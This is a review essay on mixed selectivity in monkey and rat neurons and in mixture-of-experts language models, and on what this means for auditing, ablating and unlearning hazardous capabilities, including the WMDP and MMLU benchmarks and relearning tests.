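# Mixed selectivity and the prospects for auditing or removing AI capabilities module by module

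## Selectivity, modules and capability removal explained

A neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to several unrelated things, such as the object an animal is looking at and the task the animal is doing. Mixed selectivity is common in the brain's cortex, and the artificial neurons in AI systems show it too. This matters for AI safety because developers want to be able to remove dangerous capabilities from their models. A large language model is a neural network with billions of parameters (adjustable numbers), which developers tune by having the network predict text. Some of that text is hazardous, so the finished model may be able to explain how to culture a pathogen or break into a computer network. If each such capability sat in its own part of the network, a developer could find that part, check what it does and delete it. But if most parts do many jobs, deleting one also damages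 capabilities that people want to keep.

The parts of a network that engineers can delete are neurons, layers and, in some designs, larger blocks, and these may not match the divisions between capabilities. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by 29 researchers who try to reverse-engineer neural networks, describes the task as carving a network "at its joints". It concludes that the obvious parts are not the right divisions. Single neurons respond to several kinds of features, and so do attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Whole layers seem too coarse.

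### What a unit responds to

"Selectivity" here means what a unit responds to, where a unit may be a neuron or something larger. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024) distinguish three cases in *Mixed selectivity*. A unit has pure selectivity if it responds to only one variable. It has linear mixed selectivity if it responds to several independent variables and its response is a weighted sum of its responses to each. It has nonlinear mixed selectivity if it responds to several independent variables but no such sum reproduces its response.

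Two variables with two values each are enough to show the difference. Let S be the stimulus an animal sees and C the context in which the stimulus appears.

| Selectivity of the unit | Response | S=0, C=0 | S=1, C=0 | S=0, C=1 | S=1, C=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | S | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Linear mixed | S + C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Nonlinear mixed | S × C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Adding the first and last responses in a row and subtracting the two in the middle gives 0 for the pure and linear units and 1 for the nonlinear unit. Statisticians call this remainder an interaction, and *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* defines nonlinear mixed selectivity as such an interaction.

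Nonlinear mixing can sometimes make removal easier. Suppose S stands for text about viruses and C for a request for laboratory instructions. A unit that responds only when both are present would be a good one to delete, because the model would lose only the combination and keep its virology and laboratory skills. Removal is harder when units respond to many unrelated combinations, as neurons usually do in recordings from the monkey prefrontal cortex.

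Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, warn that a neuron which looks selective for one feature may respond to others in a different task, so at least some "pure" neurons are mixed neurons that researchers have not tested enough. Similarly, a part of an AI model that responds only to biology in the texts a researcher tried may respond to other subjects in other texts.

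The presence of mixed neurons does not by itself rule out removing capabilities module by module. A module is a set of units or parameters that someone can switch off or delete as a whole, and it can contain thousands of neurons. If everything those neurons mix belongs to one capability, deleting the module can still target that capability without damaging others.

### The mixture-of-experts layer

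One widely used design comes with its blocks already separated. A language model handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries each token through a stack of layers as a list of numbers, x. In an ordinary "dense" model, every token passes through the same feed-forward network in each layer. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has many such sub-networks in a layer, the experts, along with a router that decides which of them process a given token. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, write the steps as follows:

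1. The router multiplies x by a matrix W that has one row for each expert. The result, r(x) = Wx, is a list of scores, one per expert.
2. The layer keeps the K experts with the highest scores. The others do no work on this token.
3. The router turns the scores of the chosen experts into positive weights gᵢ(x) that add up to 1.
4. Each chosen expert Eᵢ processes x, and the layer outputs the weighted sum y = Σ gᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x).

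If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and K = 2, only the first two run, and their outputs get weights of about 0.73 and 0.27.

Real models are much bigger. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) describes Cohere's Command A+, which has 128 experts, of which 8 process each token, plus one shared expert that processes every token. The model has 218 billion parameters and uses 25 billion of them for each token. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller model with the same arrangement of experts. There are about 1.4 trillion possible sets of 8 experts out of 128, and each MoE layer selects its own set. Because experts work in groups, a capability may depend on a combination that testing them one at a time would not reveal.

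Engineers introduced "experts" to save computation, so the word need not mean a specialist in a subject. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) wanted networks that could absorb more information without a proportional increase in computation, and they reported capacity gains of more than a thousandfold with minor losses of efficiency. This is still the reason for using experts, and the survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls mixture-of-experts (MoE) the main way production systems separate a model's capacity from the computation needed to run it.

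If anything, standard training discourages experts from specializing in single subjects. Developers usually add a term to the training objective that spreads tokens across the experts, so that none becomes a bottleneck. With 8 of 128 experts active, a perfectly even load means that each expert processes 6.25% of tokens. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) uses English Wikipedia text for training, and biology articles make up only about 3.7% of its tokens, so an expert that handled only biology would fall well short of an even share. Experts may still specialize to some degree, because the balancing term discourages uneven loads without preventing them. Sharkey and colleagues thought that with enough experts, each active rarely enough, individual ones might become interpretable, but nothing in standard training specifically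 encourages an expert to specialize in a subject such as virology.

### Auditing and removing

People want to use modules to audit AI capabilities and to remove them, but success at one is not necessarily evidence of success at the other. In an audit, a researcher tries to establish what a module does and whether a given capability lies only there. To remove a capability, a developer needs to be able to delete the module and lose that capability but little else.

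An audit may correctly identify modules that process a capability, yet removing them may not remove the capability. Salomone and colleagues switched off 16 experts that Command A+ uses more for code than for other text. The model became much worse at predicting the text of programming problems (its error rose by 1.29 nats, the largest such effect for any capability they tested), so these experts clearly process code. Yet the model's accuracy did not change on HumanEval, a test in which it has to write working programs. The test was small, with 60 problems and a single run, and could have missed a modest decline, so Salomone and colleagues do not claim that the model can do without these experts. Still, the test gave no sign that removing them would stop the model from programming.

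*Where Identity Lives* (2026) describes a similar case, an attempt to make models that process both images and text forget particular people. Causal tracing, a technique for finding which internal signals an answer depends on, showed a strong peak in the attention layers, but retraining those layers barely reduced what the model could report about the people. Retraining a band of feed-forward layers worked far better. The information probably passes through attention on its way to the answer but is stored elsewhere.

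Removal can also succeed when the audit's conclusion is false. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, deleted transistors one at a time from a simulated copy of the chip in the Atari games console, much as neuroscientists study brain damage, and tested the chip on three games, including Donkey Kong. Deleting any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and deleting any one of another 1,560 stopped every game. Deleting some of the others stopped only one game. It would be wrong to conclude that a transistor whose loss stopped only Donkey Kong is specific to that game, because each transistor belongs to a simple circuit, such as one that adds two numbers, that Donkey Kong happened to need and the other two games did not. Deleting the transistor does remove Donkey Kong, but it would presumably also break other games that were not tested.

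Researchers on language models have made this mistake. According to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), many of them edited the place where they thought a fact was located and took a change in the model's answer as confirmation. But a successful edit does not show that the place was necessary for the change, or that it was the best place to edit.

### Switching off, cutting out and unlearning

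Ablation means switching a module off while the model runs, to see what breaks. In an MoE model there are two common ways to do it, and they are not equivalent. Salomone and colleagues set the router's score for an unwanted expert to minus infinity before the layer makes its choice. In the example with four experts, masking the top scorer brings in the third expert, which would otherwise have been idle, and the weights become 0.73 and 0.27 for the second and third. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, instead replaced the expert's output with zero, which leaves a hole that no other expert fills. The specificity of an ablation is how far the damage stays on the intended capability. (Several papers call this "selectivity", which invites confusion with what a unit responds to.)

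To excise an expert, the developer permanently deletes its parameters and its row in the router's matrix. This should affect behavior in the same way as masking, and where Jin and colleagues measured both, the scores agreed to within one standard error. Masking is therefore an easy, reversible way to preview an excision.

Unlearning changes the values of a network's parameters, but not its structure, until the network no longer produces the chosen knowledge. It needs two sets of text: forget data, which contains the knowledge to be removed, and retain data, which contains what must be kept. According to *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026), a good method should substantially change the model's answers on forget data, including on paraphrases it has not seen, while leaving its answers on retain data much as they were. It should also take less compute than training a new model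 on cleaned text.

The obstacle is entanglement, which means that removing one capability damages another because they share parameters or computations. The idea that entanglement makes unlearning harder was for a long time only an intuition. Wybitul and colleagues tested it by training six small language models on the same Wikipedia text, using a training method that separated biology from everything else to a different degree in each, and then applying three unlearning methods to all six. Under two of the methods, the best-separated models lost roughly a quarter as much other knowledge as the most entangled model for the same amount of biology forgotten. Under the third, the advantage was only 1.3-fold and within the noise. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the training method may have changed more about the models than their entanglement, but the data and the unlearning methods were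 the same throughout, so neither can explain the difference.

### Measuring what has gone

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is one of two multiple-choice tests that recur in this research. It covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) describes 4,157 questions written by experts, who asked about precursors to dangerous knowledge and closely related topics so that the test would not itself be a manual. Each question has four options, so a model without the relevant knowledge should score about 25% by guessing, which is the score expected after complete removal. A low score shows that a model fails questions related to the hazard, but not that it would be unable to help someone build a weapon.

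MMLU measures how much general knowledge the model loses in a removal. It covers 57 academic and professional subjects, and *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) estimates expert accuracy at 89.8%. A removal looks good if the WMDP score falls toward 25% while the MMLU score holds steady. Some loss on MMLU is hard to avoid, because ten of its subjects concern biology and health, and they contain 15% of the questions.

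Good scores on both tests can still mislead. Jin and colleagues applied RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal signals on hazardous text, to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an MoE model with published weights. Its score on the biology part of WMDP fell from 83.2% to 44.1%, which removed two thirds of its margin above the 25% floor. MMLU stayed at 82.4%, so there was no apparent loss of general ability. After they trained the model further on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, the biology score rose back to 78.3%.

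This is a relearning test: further training after a removal, to see whether the removed knowledge returns. Jin and colleagues had taken the life-science material out of the instruction data, so the model can hardly have learned its biology afresh. Most of the knowledge had probably been in the parameters all along, with RMU blocking its way out. (When the further training does include the forgotten subject, a rebound is harder to interpret, since any capable model can learn from a textbook. The fair comparison is then with a model that never had the knowledge.)

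### Models with published weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests and answers, watch for misuse and close accounts. With those safeguards, a model that still contains hazardous knowledge may be tolerable. Once the company publishes the weights (the model's parameters), anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without the filters and train away its habit of refusing, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Safety then depends on what the parameters contain. Ablation by masking an expert is useless here, because the expert is still in the file and the recipient can switch it back on. The relearning test also becomes more realistic, since people routinely fine-tune open models for their own purposes.

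Some users, such as vaccine researchers and people who defend computer networks, have good reasons to want the hazardous knowledge. A developer could keep the original model for them and publish an unlearned copy, but would then have to train and maintain two models. If a module held the capability and little else, the developer could use one model for both groups, keeping the module for authorized users and removing it from the public release.

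## What recordings from the brain show about mixed selectivity

The brain is a learned network, and researchers have both recorded what its single units respond to and switched off whole regions. It therefore offers some evidence on whether mixing makes a capability hard to remove. Much of the debate starts from a 2013 analysis by Mattia Rigotti and colleagues, whom Vaccari and colleagues credit with coining the term "mixed selectivity".

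### An experiment with 24 conditions

Rigotti's team analyzed recordings of 237 neurons from area 46, part of the prefrontal cortex, in two monkeys. On each trial the monkey saw one of four objects, waited, saw one of the other three, and waited again before a memory test. In some blocks of trials the monkey had to recognize the sequence when it appeared again. In others it had to recall the sequence by looking at the two objects in their original order when they appeared beside a third. Four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two kinds of test make 24 conditions.

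A large proportion of the neurons had nonlinear mixed selectivity. One responded to object C when it came first, and more strongly in recognition blocks. Another responded mostly to objects A and D when they came second, but only in recall blocks and only after object C. Physiologists had often seen such neurons but rarely analyzed them, because their responses look disordered. Rigotti's team argued that this disorder is useful to the neurons that receive the signals.

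### What a readout gains from a mixed neuron

A simple model of a receiving neuron is a linear readout. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and fires if the sum is above a threshold t. Suppose two pure neurons have responses a and b, each either 0 or 1, and the readout should fire when exactly one of them is active. This rule is called exclusive or (XOR).

No linear readout of a and b can implement this rule. The readout must not fire when both inputs are 0, so the threshold t cannot be negative. It must fire when only one input is active, so each weight must be larger than t. Since t is not negative, the sum of the weights is also larger than t, and the readout fires when both inputs are active, which breaks the rule. Adding a linear mixed neuron such as a + b doesn't help, because any weighted sum that includes it is still a weighted sum of a and b.

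A nonlinear mixed neuron with response ab, which is active only when both of the others are, solves the problem:

| a | b | ab | a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is XOR, and a threshold of one half turns it into a yes or no. On a graph with one axis per neuron, the responses of a and b put the four conditions at the corners of a square, and no straight line separates one diagonal pair from the other. The third neuron, ab, adds a third axis and moves one corner along it, so a plane can separate the pairs. Linear readouts of a and b can produce 14 of the 16 ways to label four conditions yes or no, and adding ab lets them produce all 16.

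The dimensionality of the population, d, is the number of axes needed to place all the response patterns. More dimensions allow more yes/no readouts, roughly 2^d. With 24 conditions there are 2^24 possible readouts, or about 16.8 million, and d cannot exceed 24. Rigotti's team estimated how many of these a linear readout could produce on trials it had not seen, and used that count to estimate d.

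During the wait after the second object, the dimensionality d rose to the maximum of 24 as the team included more neurons. A simulated population of pure neurons with the same amount of noise stayed below 8 dimensions, which allows fewer than 256 readouts. This fits the seven axes that pure neurons need: three to tell four first objects apart, three for the second object and one for the kind of test.

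The figure of 24 depends partly on neurons created by resampling. To study populations larger than the 237 recorded neurons, the team copied recorded neurons and swapped the object labels, so that a response to object A became a response to object B, for example. They checked that this did not create artificial dimensions. The recorded neurons alone did not reach 24, so the figure describes what a larger population would do if it resembled the sample.

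High dimensionality does not by itself make removal difficult. A population would also have 24 dimensions if each neuron responded in just one of the 24 conditions, and a surgeon could then remove the response to one condition precisely by deleting its neurons. Rigotti's team ruled out this arrangement. Most neurons were active in many conditions, and the most specialized ones contributed little to the dimensionality. Deleting the neurons that respond in one condition would therefore disturb the patterns for many others.

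A 2016 review by Fusi, Miller and Rigotti makes the general case for mixing. As Vaccari and colleagues summarize it, nonlinear mixed neurons support many more readouts than the same number of linear ones. An animal could then learn a new task by adjusting the readout, without rebuilding the population that feeds it. (There are other explanations of why networks mix, including a shortage of units relative to the number of things they have to represent.)

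### What changed when the monkeys made mistakes

If the extra dimensions help the animal, there should be fewer of them when it gets the answer wrong. Rigotti's team tested this on the recall trials, since the monkeys made too few errors in recognition. They used the 121 neurons that had enough correct and error trials. There were 12 recall conditions, so the dimensionality could be at most 12. It was close to that maximum on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials.

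A decoder (a program trained to infer a variable from neural activity) could identify both objects as well on error trials as on correct ones, so the monkeys had not simply forgotten them. The team then separated each neuron's response into a linear and a nonlinear part. The difference between correct and error trials remained when they removed the linear part but became negligible when they removed the nonlinear part.

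This is good evidence that nonlinear mixing is correlated with success on this task, but it doesn't show that the mixing causes success. Rigotti's team suggested that signals unrelated to the task might have disrupted the mixing on error trials. If so, something like a lapse of attention could have caused both the lower dimensionality and the mistake. To find out whether the mixing is necessary, researchers would have to disrupt it and see whether errors follow.

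### Information that single neurons do not reveal

In the result that matters most for auditing, the team added noise to each neuron's recorded responses until its average response was the same in recall and recognition blocks. By the usual criterion, no neuron was then selective for the kind of test, but a decoder could still infer it from the population. The same was true when the team removed selectivity for the identity of the first object or of the second.

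A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose neuron 1 is active when the object is A and silent when it is B. Neuron 2 is active for object A in recognition blocks and for object B in recall blocks. Averaged over the two objects, neither neuron prefers either kind of test. But together they give it away: if both are active, the object is A and the test is recognition, and if only neuron 1 is active, the test is recall. (No weighted sum of these two neurons gives the answer, because it is XOR again, so a linear decoder would miss it too.)

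An auditor of an AI model might look for units that respond more, on average, to hazardous text than to other text, and then delete them. The monkey data suggest that this could leave much of the information behind, spread over units the auditor did not flag. I would not rely much on the exact amount, because decoding was at chance early in the trial, improved only as the monkey had more to remember, and was better when the decoder had more neurons to use. Successful decoding shows that the information is present but doesn't show whether the monkey uses it.

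### Mixing as protection against noise

Mixing may also help the brain cope with noise in its neurons. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, compared codes that mix features to different degrees. In their model, a stimulus has K features, such as shape and color, and each feature has n possible values. In a code of order O, each neuron responds to one combination of values of O features. Order 1 is pure selectivity, with one neuron for "red" and another for "square". In a code of order 2, a neuron might respond only to red squares.

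Three quantities describe each code:

- The number of neurons is C(K,O) × n^O, where C(K,O) is the number of ways to choose O features out of K.
- The energy spent on a stimulus is C(K,O), because one neuron is active for each choice of features.
- The squared distance between the two most similar response patterns is 2 × C(K−1,O−1). Changing one feature affects every group of neurons that includes that feature, and in each such group one neuron switches off and another switches on.

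Dividing the squared distance by the energy gives 2O/K, so for the same energy, more mixing moves the patterns further apart. With two features, going from pure to fully mixed neurons doubles the squared distance. The distance matters because noise causes an error only if it pushes a pattern more than halfway to its neighbor, and large pushes are much rarer than small ones. Johnston and colleagues found that in many cases mixed codes made orders of magnitude fewer errors than pure codes with the same number of spikes.

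Codes that mix more features need more neurons. With six features of ten values each, a pure code needs 60 neurons, a code of order 2 needs 1,500 and a fully mixed code needs a million.

This argument explains why a brain might mix features, but not whether anyone could separate them again. In the fully mixed code, each stimulus has its own neuron, so deleting that neuron would remove only that stimulus. But Johnston and colleagues point out that rotating the code, which spreads each stimulus over almost all the neurons, keeps the distances the same. The rotated code is therefore just as reliable as the original but harder to edit.

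### Studies that found little mixing

Nonlinear mixing is more common in some brain areas than in others. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, recorded from two monkeys judging whether two squares, shown three seconds apart, appeared in the same place. They counted a neuron as nonlinear if its preference for certain places depended on whether the square came first or second. Only 35 of 404 prefrontal neurons (8.7%) and 29 of 654 parietal neurons (4.4%) met this standard. About 5% of neurons without this dependence would pass their statistical test, so the parietal figure is no higher than expected by chance.

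Dang and colleagues also found no drop in nonlinear mixing on error trials, contrary to the 2013 result. The average interaction score in the prefrontal cortex was 0.95 on correct trials and 0.96 on error trials. This test gives a score of about 1 when there is no interaction, so there was hardly any mixing even on correct trials. They warn that this low starting level may have hidden a decline.

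Part of the disagreement with Rigotti's team probably comes from what each group measured. A count of significant neurons leaves out weak interactions, while a population decoder can add up many weak interactions into a strong signal. The tasks also differed, with three variables in the earlier experiment and two in this one.

The difference between brain areas looks better supported. It remained when Dang and colleagues compared samples with equal overall selectivity. Zhou, Rosen and colleagues (2021) also found that prefrontal neurons combined visible and remembered stimuli more nonlinearly than neurons in a parietal area called LIP (*Distributed functions of prefrontal and parietal cortices during sequential categorical decisions*).

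### Groups of neurons or a random spread

How the mixtures are distributed across neurons matters more for removal than how many neurons have mixed selectivity. If neurons fall into groups whose members all respond to the same thing, or to the same mixture of things, a surgeon could remove one group, but no such groups exist if every neuron mixes things in its own proportions.

Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014), in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, looked for such groups in the parietal cortex of rats. The rats heard clicks, saw flashes, or both, and reported whether the rate was high or low by moving to one of two ports. Some neurons responded to the choice, some to whether the trial used sound or light, and most to both. The mixtures seemed randomly distributed across neurons, with no evidence of separate groups.

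In theory, if information about a variable is spread randomly across a population, a readout can estimate the variable from almost any sufficiently large set of neurons. This is convenient for the brain, but it makes the information hard to remove, because the remaining neurons can still supply it after some are deleted.

The orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in economic choices, seems to be organized differently. In *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019) analyzed 1,008 neurons from two monkeys that chose between different amounts of two juices. They first grouped the neurons by how similar their responses were, then decided which variables the groups might represent. The groups matched variables such as the value of one juice on offer and which juice the monkey chose. The test that Raposo and colleagues had used on the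 rats also indicated clear categories in these neurons.

The number of categories is less certain. The new method favored two variables, while earlier analyses of the same kind of data had favored four. Blanchard and colleagues had concluded that orbitofrontal neurons in monkeys do not fall into categories at all. Their monkeys chose between gambles that differed in the size of the prize and in whether the animal would learn the result early, and the neurons responded to mixtures of these two variables.

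Onken and colleagues object that this may result from the variables Blanchard's team chose. Suppose one group of neurons represents the value of the early-result gamble and another represents the value of the late-result gamble. An analyst who describes each neuron by its responses to prize size and early results will see mixtures, even though the neurons fall into two clean categories. Auditors of language models face the same difficulty, since a unit that looks mixed in terms of "biology" and "instructions" may be pure in terms of a variable that nobody tested.

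Vaccari and colleagues describe an intermediate case in recordings from the parietal cortex of a paralyzed patient who imagined or attempted movements of the hand or shoulder. Different groups of neurons represented the two body parts, but each group randomly mixed information about the side of the body and about whether the movement was imagined or attempted. If an AI model were organized this way, a developer could remove its representation of one body part by deleting the whole group.

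### How training changes the mixture

Mixed selectivity is partly a product of learning. Dang, Jaffe and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence of Non-Linear Mixed Selectivity in Prefrontal Cortex after Training*, recorded from monkeys that watched shapes on a screen, and again after the monkeys had learned to remember them. Training modestly increased the share of nonlinear neurons in the location task but not in the shape task, even when the monkeys had to remember a shape and a location together. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* compares mice that had learned to combine a remembered cue with a visible one with untrained mice that ran through the same maze. It reports that mixed cells emerged through learning.

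Random wiring would produce neurons with mixed selectivity even without training. But *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity* (Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2014) found that models with fixed random connections only partly explain the mixed selectivity in prefrontal recordings.

More training does not always add dimensions to neural activity. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) followed two monkeys from their first exposure to an XOR rule. A blue cue followed by a square or a green cue followed by a diamond led to a reward, and the other two pairs did not. The team recorded 376 prefrontal neurons in total, with a new sample in each session.

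Early in learning, the neurons mixed color, shape and their XOR combination at random, and a decoder could infer all three. Later, the population's activity had fewer dimensions. The decoder became worse at inferring color and shape separately, and at inferring the shape's width, which was never relevant to the task. It remained as good at inferring the XOR combination, which predicted the reward.

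This is compatible with the studies in which training increased nonlinear mixing. A neuron that responds only to the XOR combination counts as nonlinear when the variables are color and shape, so the share of nonlinear neurons can rise while the number of dimensions falls. Such a neuron would also be a good target for deletion.

People show signs of similar compression. *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (Flesch, Juechems and colleagues, 2022) reports brain scans of volunteers who judged pictures of trees by their branches in one context and by their leaves in another. In prefrontal and parietal areas, activity patterns represented the relevant feature along a separate axis for each context and largely suppressed the irrelevant one. Brain scans pool the activity of many neurons, so these results provide little information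 about single neurons. The team also examined earlier recordings from two monkeys and found strong support for the same arrangement in only one.

Wójcik and colleagues limit their conclusion to animals that keep practicing a single task. The monkeys in the 2013 analysis switched between two tasks and had many more combinations to distinguish, which may be why their neural activity stayed high-dimensional after training. Language models learn a huge number of tasks at once, so the compressed codes of monkeys that practice one rule are probably a poor guide to these models.

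### What happens when researchers silence a region

All of this evidence concerns what neurons represent. Researchers have to interfere with neurons to find out whether an animal needs them. The rat parietal cortex is a good place to test this because its neurons respond to many things.

In the recordings, the posterior parietal cortex seemed to take part equally in decisions about sound and light. Raposo (2015), in *The role of posterior parietal cortex in multisensory decision-making*, reports that 35.5% of neurons signaled the upcoming choice on sound trials and 37.3% on light trials. Neurons that preferred one choice on sound trials also tended to prefer it on light trials, with a correlation of 0.74. From these recordings alone, one would expect both abilities to suffer if the region stopped working.

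Raposo and coworkers silenced the region in two rats with muscimol, a drug that suppresses neural activity, and in two others with a genetic method that let them see how far the silencing had spread. Under both methods, the rats judged flashes less accurately, but their judgments of clicks did not measurably change. In one rat on muscimol, the spread of errors in judging flashes rose from 2.64 to 4.67 events per second. Tested individually, three of the four rats were significantly impaired on flashes and none on clicks.

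With so few rats, the size of the effect is uncertain, but other experiments found an effect in the same direction. In *Posterior parietal cortex guides visual decisions in rats*, Licata, Kaufman and colleagues (2017) disrupted the region with light-sensitive proteins and again found deficits largely limited to visual decisions. They also found much larger neural responses to individual flashes than to individual clicks. They concluded that the region processes visual signals, which some other part of the brain then adds up into a decision. According to *Task-dependent representations of stimulus and choice in mouse parietal cortex*, several groups have shown that rodents need this region for visual decisions and that it plays a minimal role in simple decisions based on sound or touch.

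The choice signals on sound trials were therefore real, but the rats did not need them for the task. The signals may have been copies of a decision made elsewhere, or the rats may use them for something the experiment did not test. The same two explanations are possible when an auditor finds a capability's signal in a group of experts.

Recordings from several brain areas at once can suggest where to intervene. In *Frontal Eye Field Leads a Distributed Oculomotor Circuit for Abstract Categorical Decisions*, Zhu, Shirhatti and colleagues (2026) found signals for the category of a moving pattern in three connected areas of the monkey brain. The signals appeared first in the frontal eye field, an area that helps to control eye movements. When the team temporarily silenced that area, the monkeys became worse at categorizing the patterns. This confirmed that the area mattered for the task, which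 the order of the signals had only suggested.

The rat experiments are mildly encouraging for removing capabilities module by module. Most neurons in the silenced region were mixed, yet silencing it impaired only vision in the researchers' tests. Switching off a module full of mixed neurons can therefore have a specific effect, provided that the rest of the network can do without the module's other contributions.

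But the tests covered only one kind of decision. The parietal cortex also has roles in movement and navigation, and silencing it might well have disturbed those. The rats could also still judge the flashes to some extent, either because the drug missed some of the neurons or because other regions can also support this ability.

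## Theory of when networks form modules and when they mix

In recordings from animals, neurons form clean groups in some brain areas and mix variables at random in others. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of why in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*. They derive the code that keeps a network's activity lowest and find that it depends on which combinations of variables occur in the data.

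### The cheapest code for two variables

The network in the theory receives a list of variables, s, and encodes them in the firing rates of its neurons, z. Each rate is a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant, so z = W_in s + b_in. A second weighted sum must recover the variables exactly: s = W_out z + b_out. Neurons cannot fire at negative rates, so no entry of z may fall below zero. Among the codes that meet these conditions, Dorrell and colleagues look for the one with the lowest value of

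average of ‖z‖² + λ(‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²).

The first term is the energy the neurons use to fire. The second is a penalty on strong connections, and λ sets how much it counts.

An example with two variables, s₁ and s₂, and four equally common situations shows how the outcome depends on the data. In one dataset, the variables take all four combinations of −1 and 1, forming the corners of a square. In the other, one variable is always 0 when the other is −1 or 1, so the four points form a diamond and the square's corners never occur. A pure code has one neuron for s₁ and one for s₂. A mixed code has one neuron for (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and one for (s₁ − s₂)/√2. The mixed code is the pure code rotated by 45 degrees, so both have the same penalty on connections and only the penalty on firing differs.

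| Dataset | Firing cost, pure code | Firing cost, mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Square: all corners occur | 4 | 6 |
| Diamond: no corner occurs | 3 | 2 |

The difference comes from the constant added to each neuron's firing rate to keep it from going negative. A pure neuron needs a constant of 1 in both datasets. In the square, s₁ and s₂ can both be at their lowest at once, so a mixed neuron needs a constant of 1.41, which raises its firing in every situation. In the diamond, they can't both be at their lowest at once, so 0.71 is enough.

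Two variables are range-independent if each can still reach its extremes when the other is at an extreme, as in the square. Dorrell and colleagues prove that the optimal code gives range-independent variables separate neurons. Range independence is a weaker requirement than statistical independence. If s₁ and s₂ agree in 90% of situations but all four corners still occur, the costs remain 4 and 6. The variables in the diamond are uncorrelated, but the optimal code mixes them.

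Range independence guarantees separation, but some variables that fall slightly short of it also get separate neurons. The exact condition for two variables with an average of zero, each oriented so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum, is that every pair of nonzero weights w₁ and w₂ satisfies

[min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂)]² + 2w₁w₂⟨s₁s₂⟩ > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)²,

where ⟨s₁s₂⟩ is the average product of the two variables. For the diamond, weights of 1 and 1 give 1 on the left and 2 on the right, so the condition fails. The balance λ does not appear in it. The boundary can also be very sharp: Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which removing a single point turned the best code from pure to mixed.

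### Tests in trained networks and grid cells

The proof covers only linear networks, so Dorrell and colleagues trained nonlinear ones to see whether the pattern holds. One network was given images with a single lit pixel and had to output which region the pixel was in and its position within that region. When the training data included all combinations of region and position, the hidden neurons separated the two variables. Removing extreme combinations made the neurons increasingly mixed, but removing combinations along the diagonal did not. Correlating the variables while keeping the extreme combinations caused less mixing than removing those combinations. Even independent variables ended up mixed unless training penalized activity and large weights and kept firing rates from going negative.

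The theory also offers an explanation for two recordings that seemed to conflict. Grid cells in the entorhinal cortex fire when an animal is at any of the places that form a regular lattice. In an experiment by Butler and colleagues, rewards rotated the lattice but the cells still responded only to place. In one by Boccara and colleagues, the lattice warped toward the rewards, so the cells mixed place with reward. Boccara's team kept the possible reward sites fixed for the day, which made some combinations of place and reward impossible. Butler's team alternated fixed rewards with randomly placed ones, so every combination could occur.

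Dorrell and colleagues reproduced the difference in simulated networks that tracked their own position and their displacement from a reward. The networks used separate neurons for the two variables when some of the training rooms had randomly placed rewards, and mixed neurons when every room had rewards in fixed places. Since the theory came after both experiments, a new experiment designed to test it would be stronger evidence.

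### Mixed neurons that the task does not require

Rigotti and colleagues explained mixing by its usefulness to a linear readout. Dorrell and colleagues think this is probably right for some brain areas, but they add two explanations that apply even when the task doesn't require complicated combinations of variables. First, mixing saves energy when some extreme combinations of the variables' values never occur. Second, some neurons only look mixed because the researchers left out a variable. In one simulation, a network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron encoded one object. To an analyst who knew about only two of the objects, the neurons encoding the third would seem to mix those two.

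If the theory applies to language models, hazardous knowledge would be most entangled with the harmless knowledge closest to it. Text about advanced virology nearly always draws on ordinary biology, so a network could save energy by letting the two share neurons. Virology and French can occur in any combination, so they should get separate neurons.

This is an extrapolation, and it may fail for two reasons. First, standard training of language models penalizes large weights but usually not activity, and in the theory, the penalty on activity separates the variables. Second, rare combinations may matter less than the theory implies, because the proof assumes that the network recovers every variable perfectly. Dorrell and colleagues gave a network the four corners of a square but made one corner occur only 1% of the time. The neurons separated the variables when errors were penalized heavily,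 but with a lighter penalty the network ignored the rare corner and mixed the variables.

### Noise, activation functions and the size of the input

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, reach a similar conclusion about penalties from a different starting point. They trained small networks with four inputs and four outputs, where each output depended on only one input. Ideally, the network would form four modules, each carrying one input to its output. Ordinary training did not find this solution, because far more solutions mix the inputs in early layers and unmix them later.

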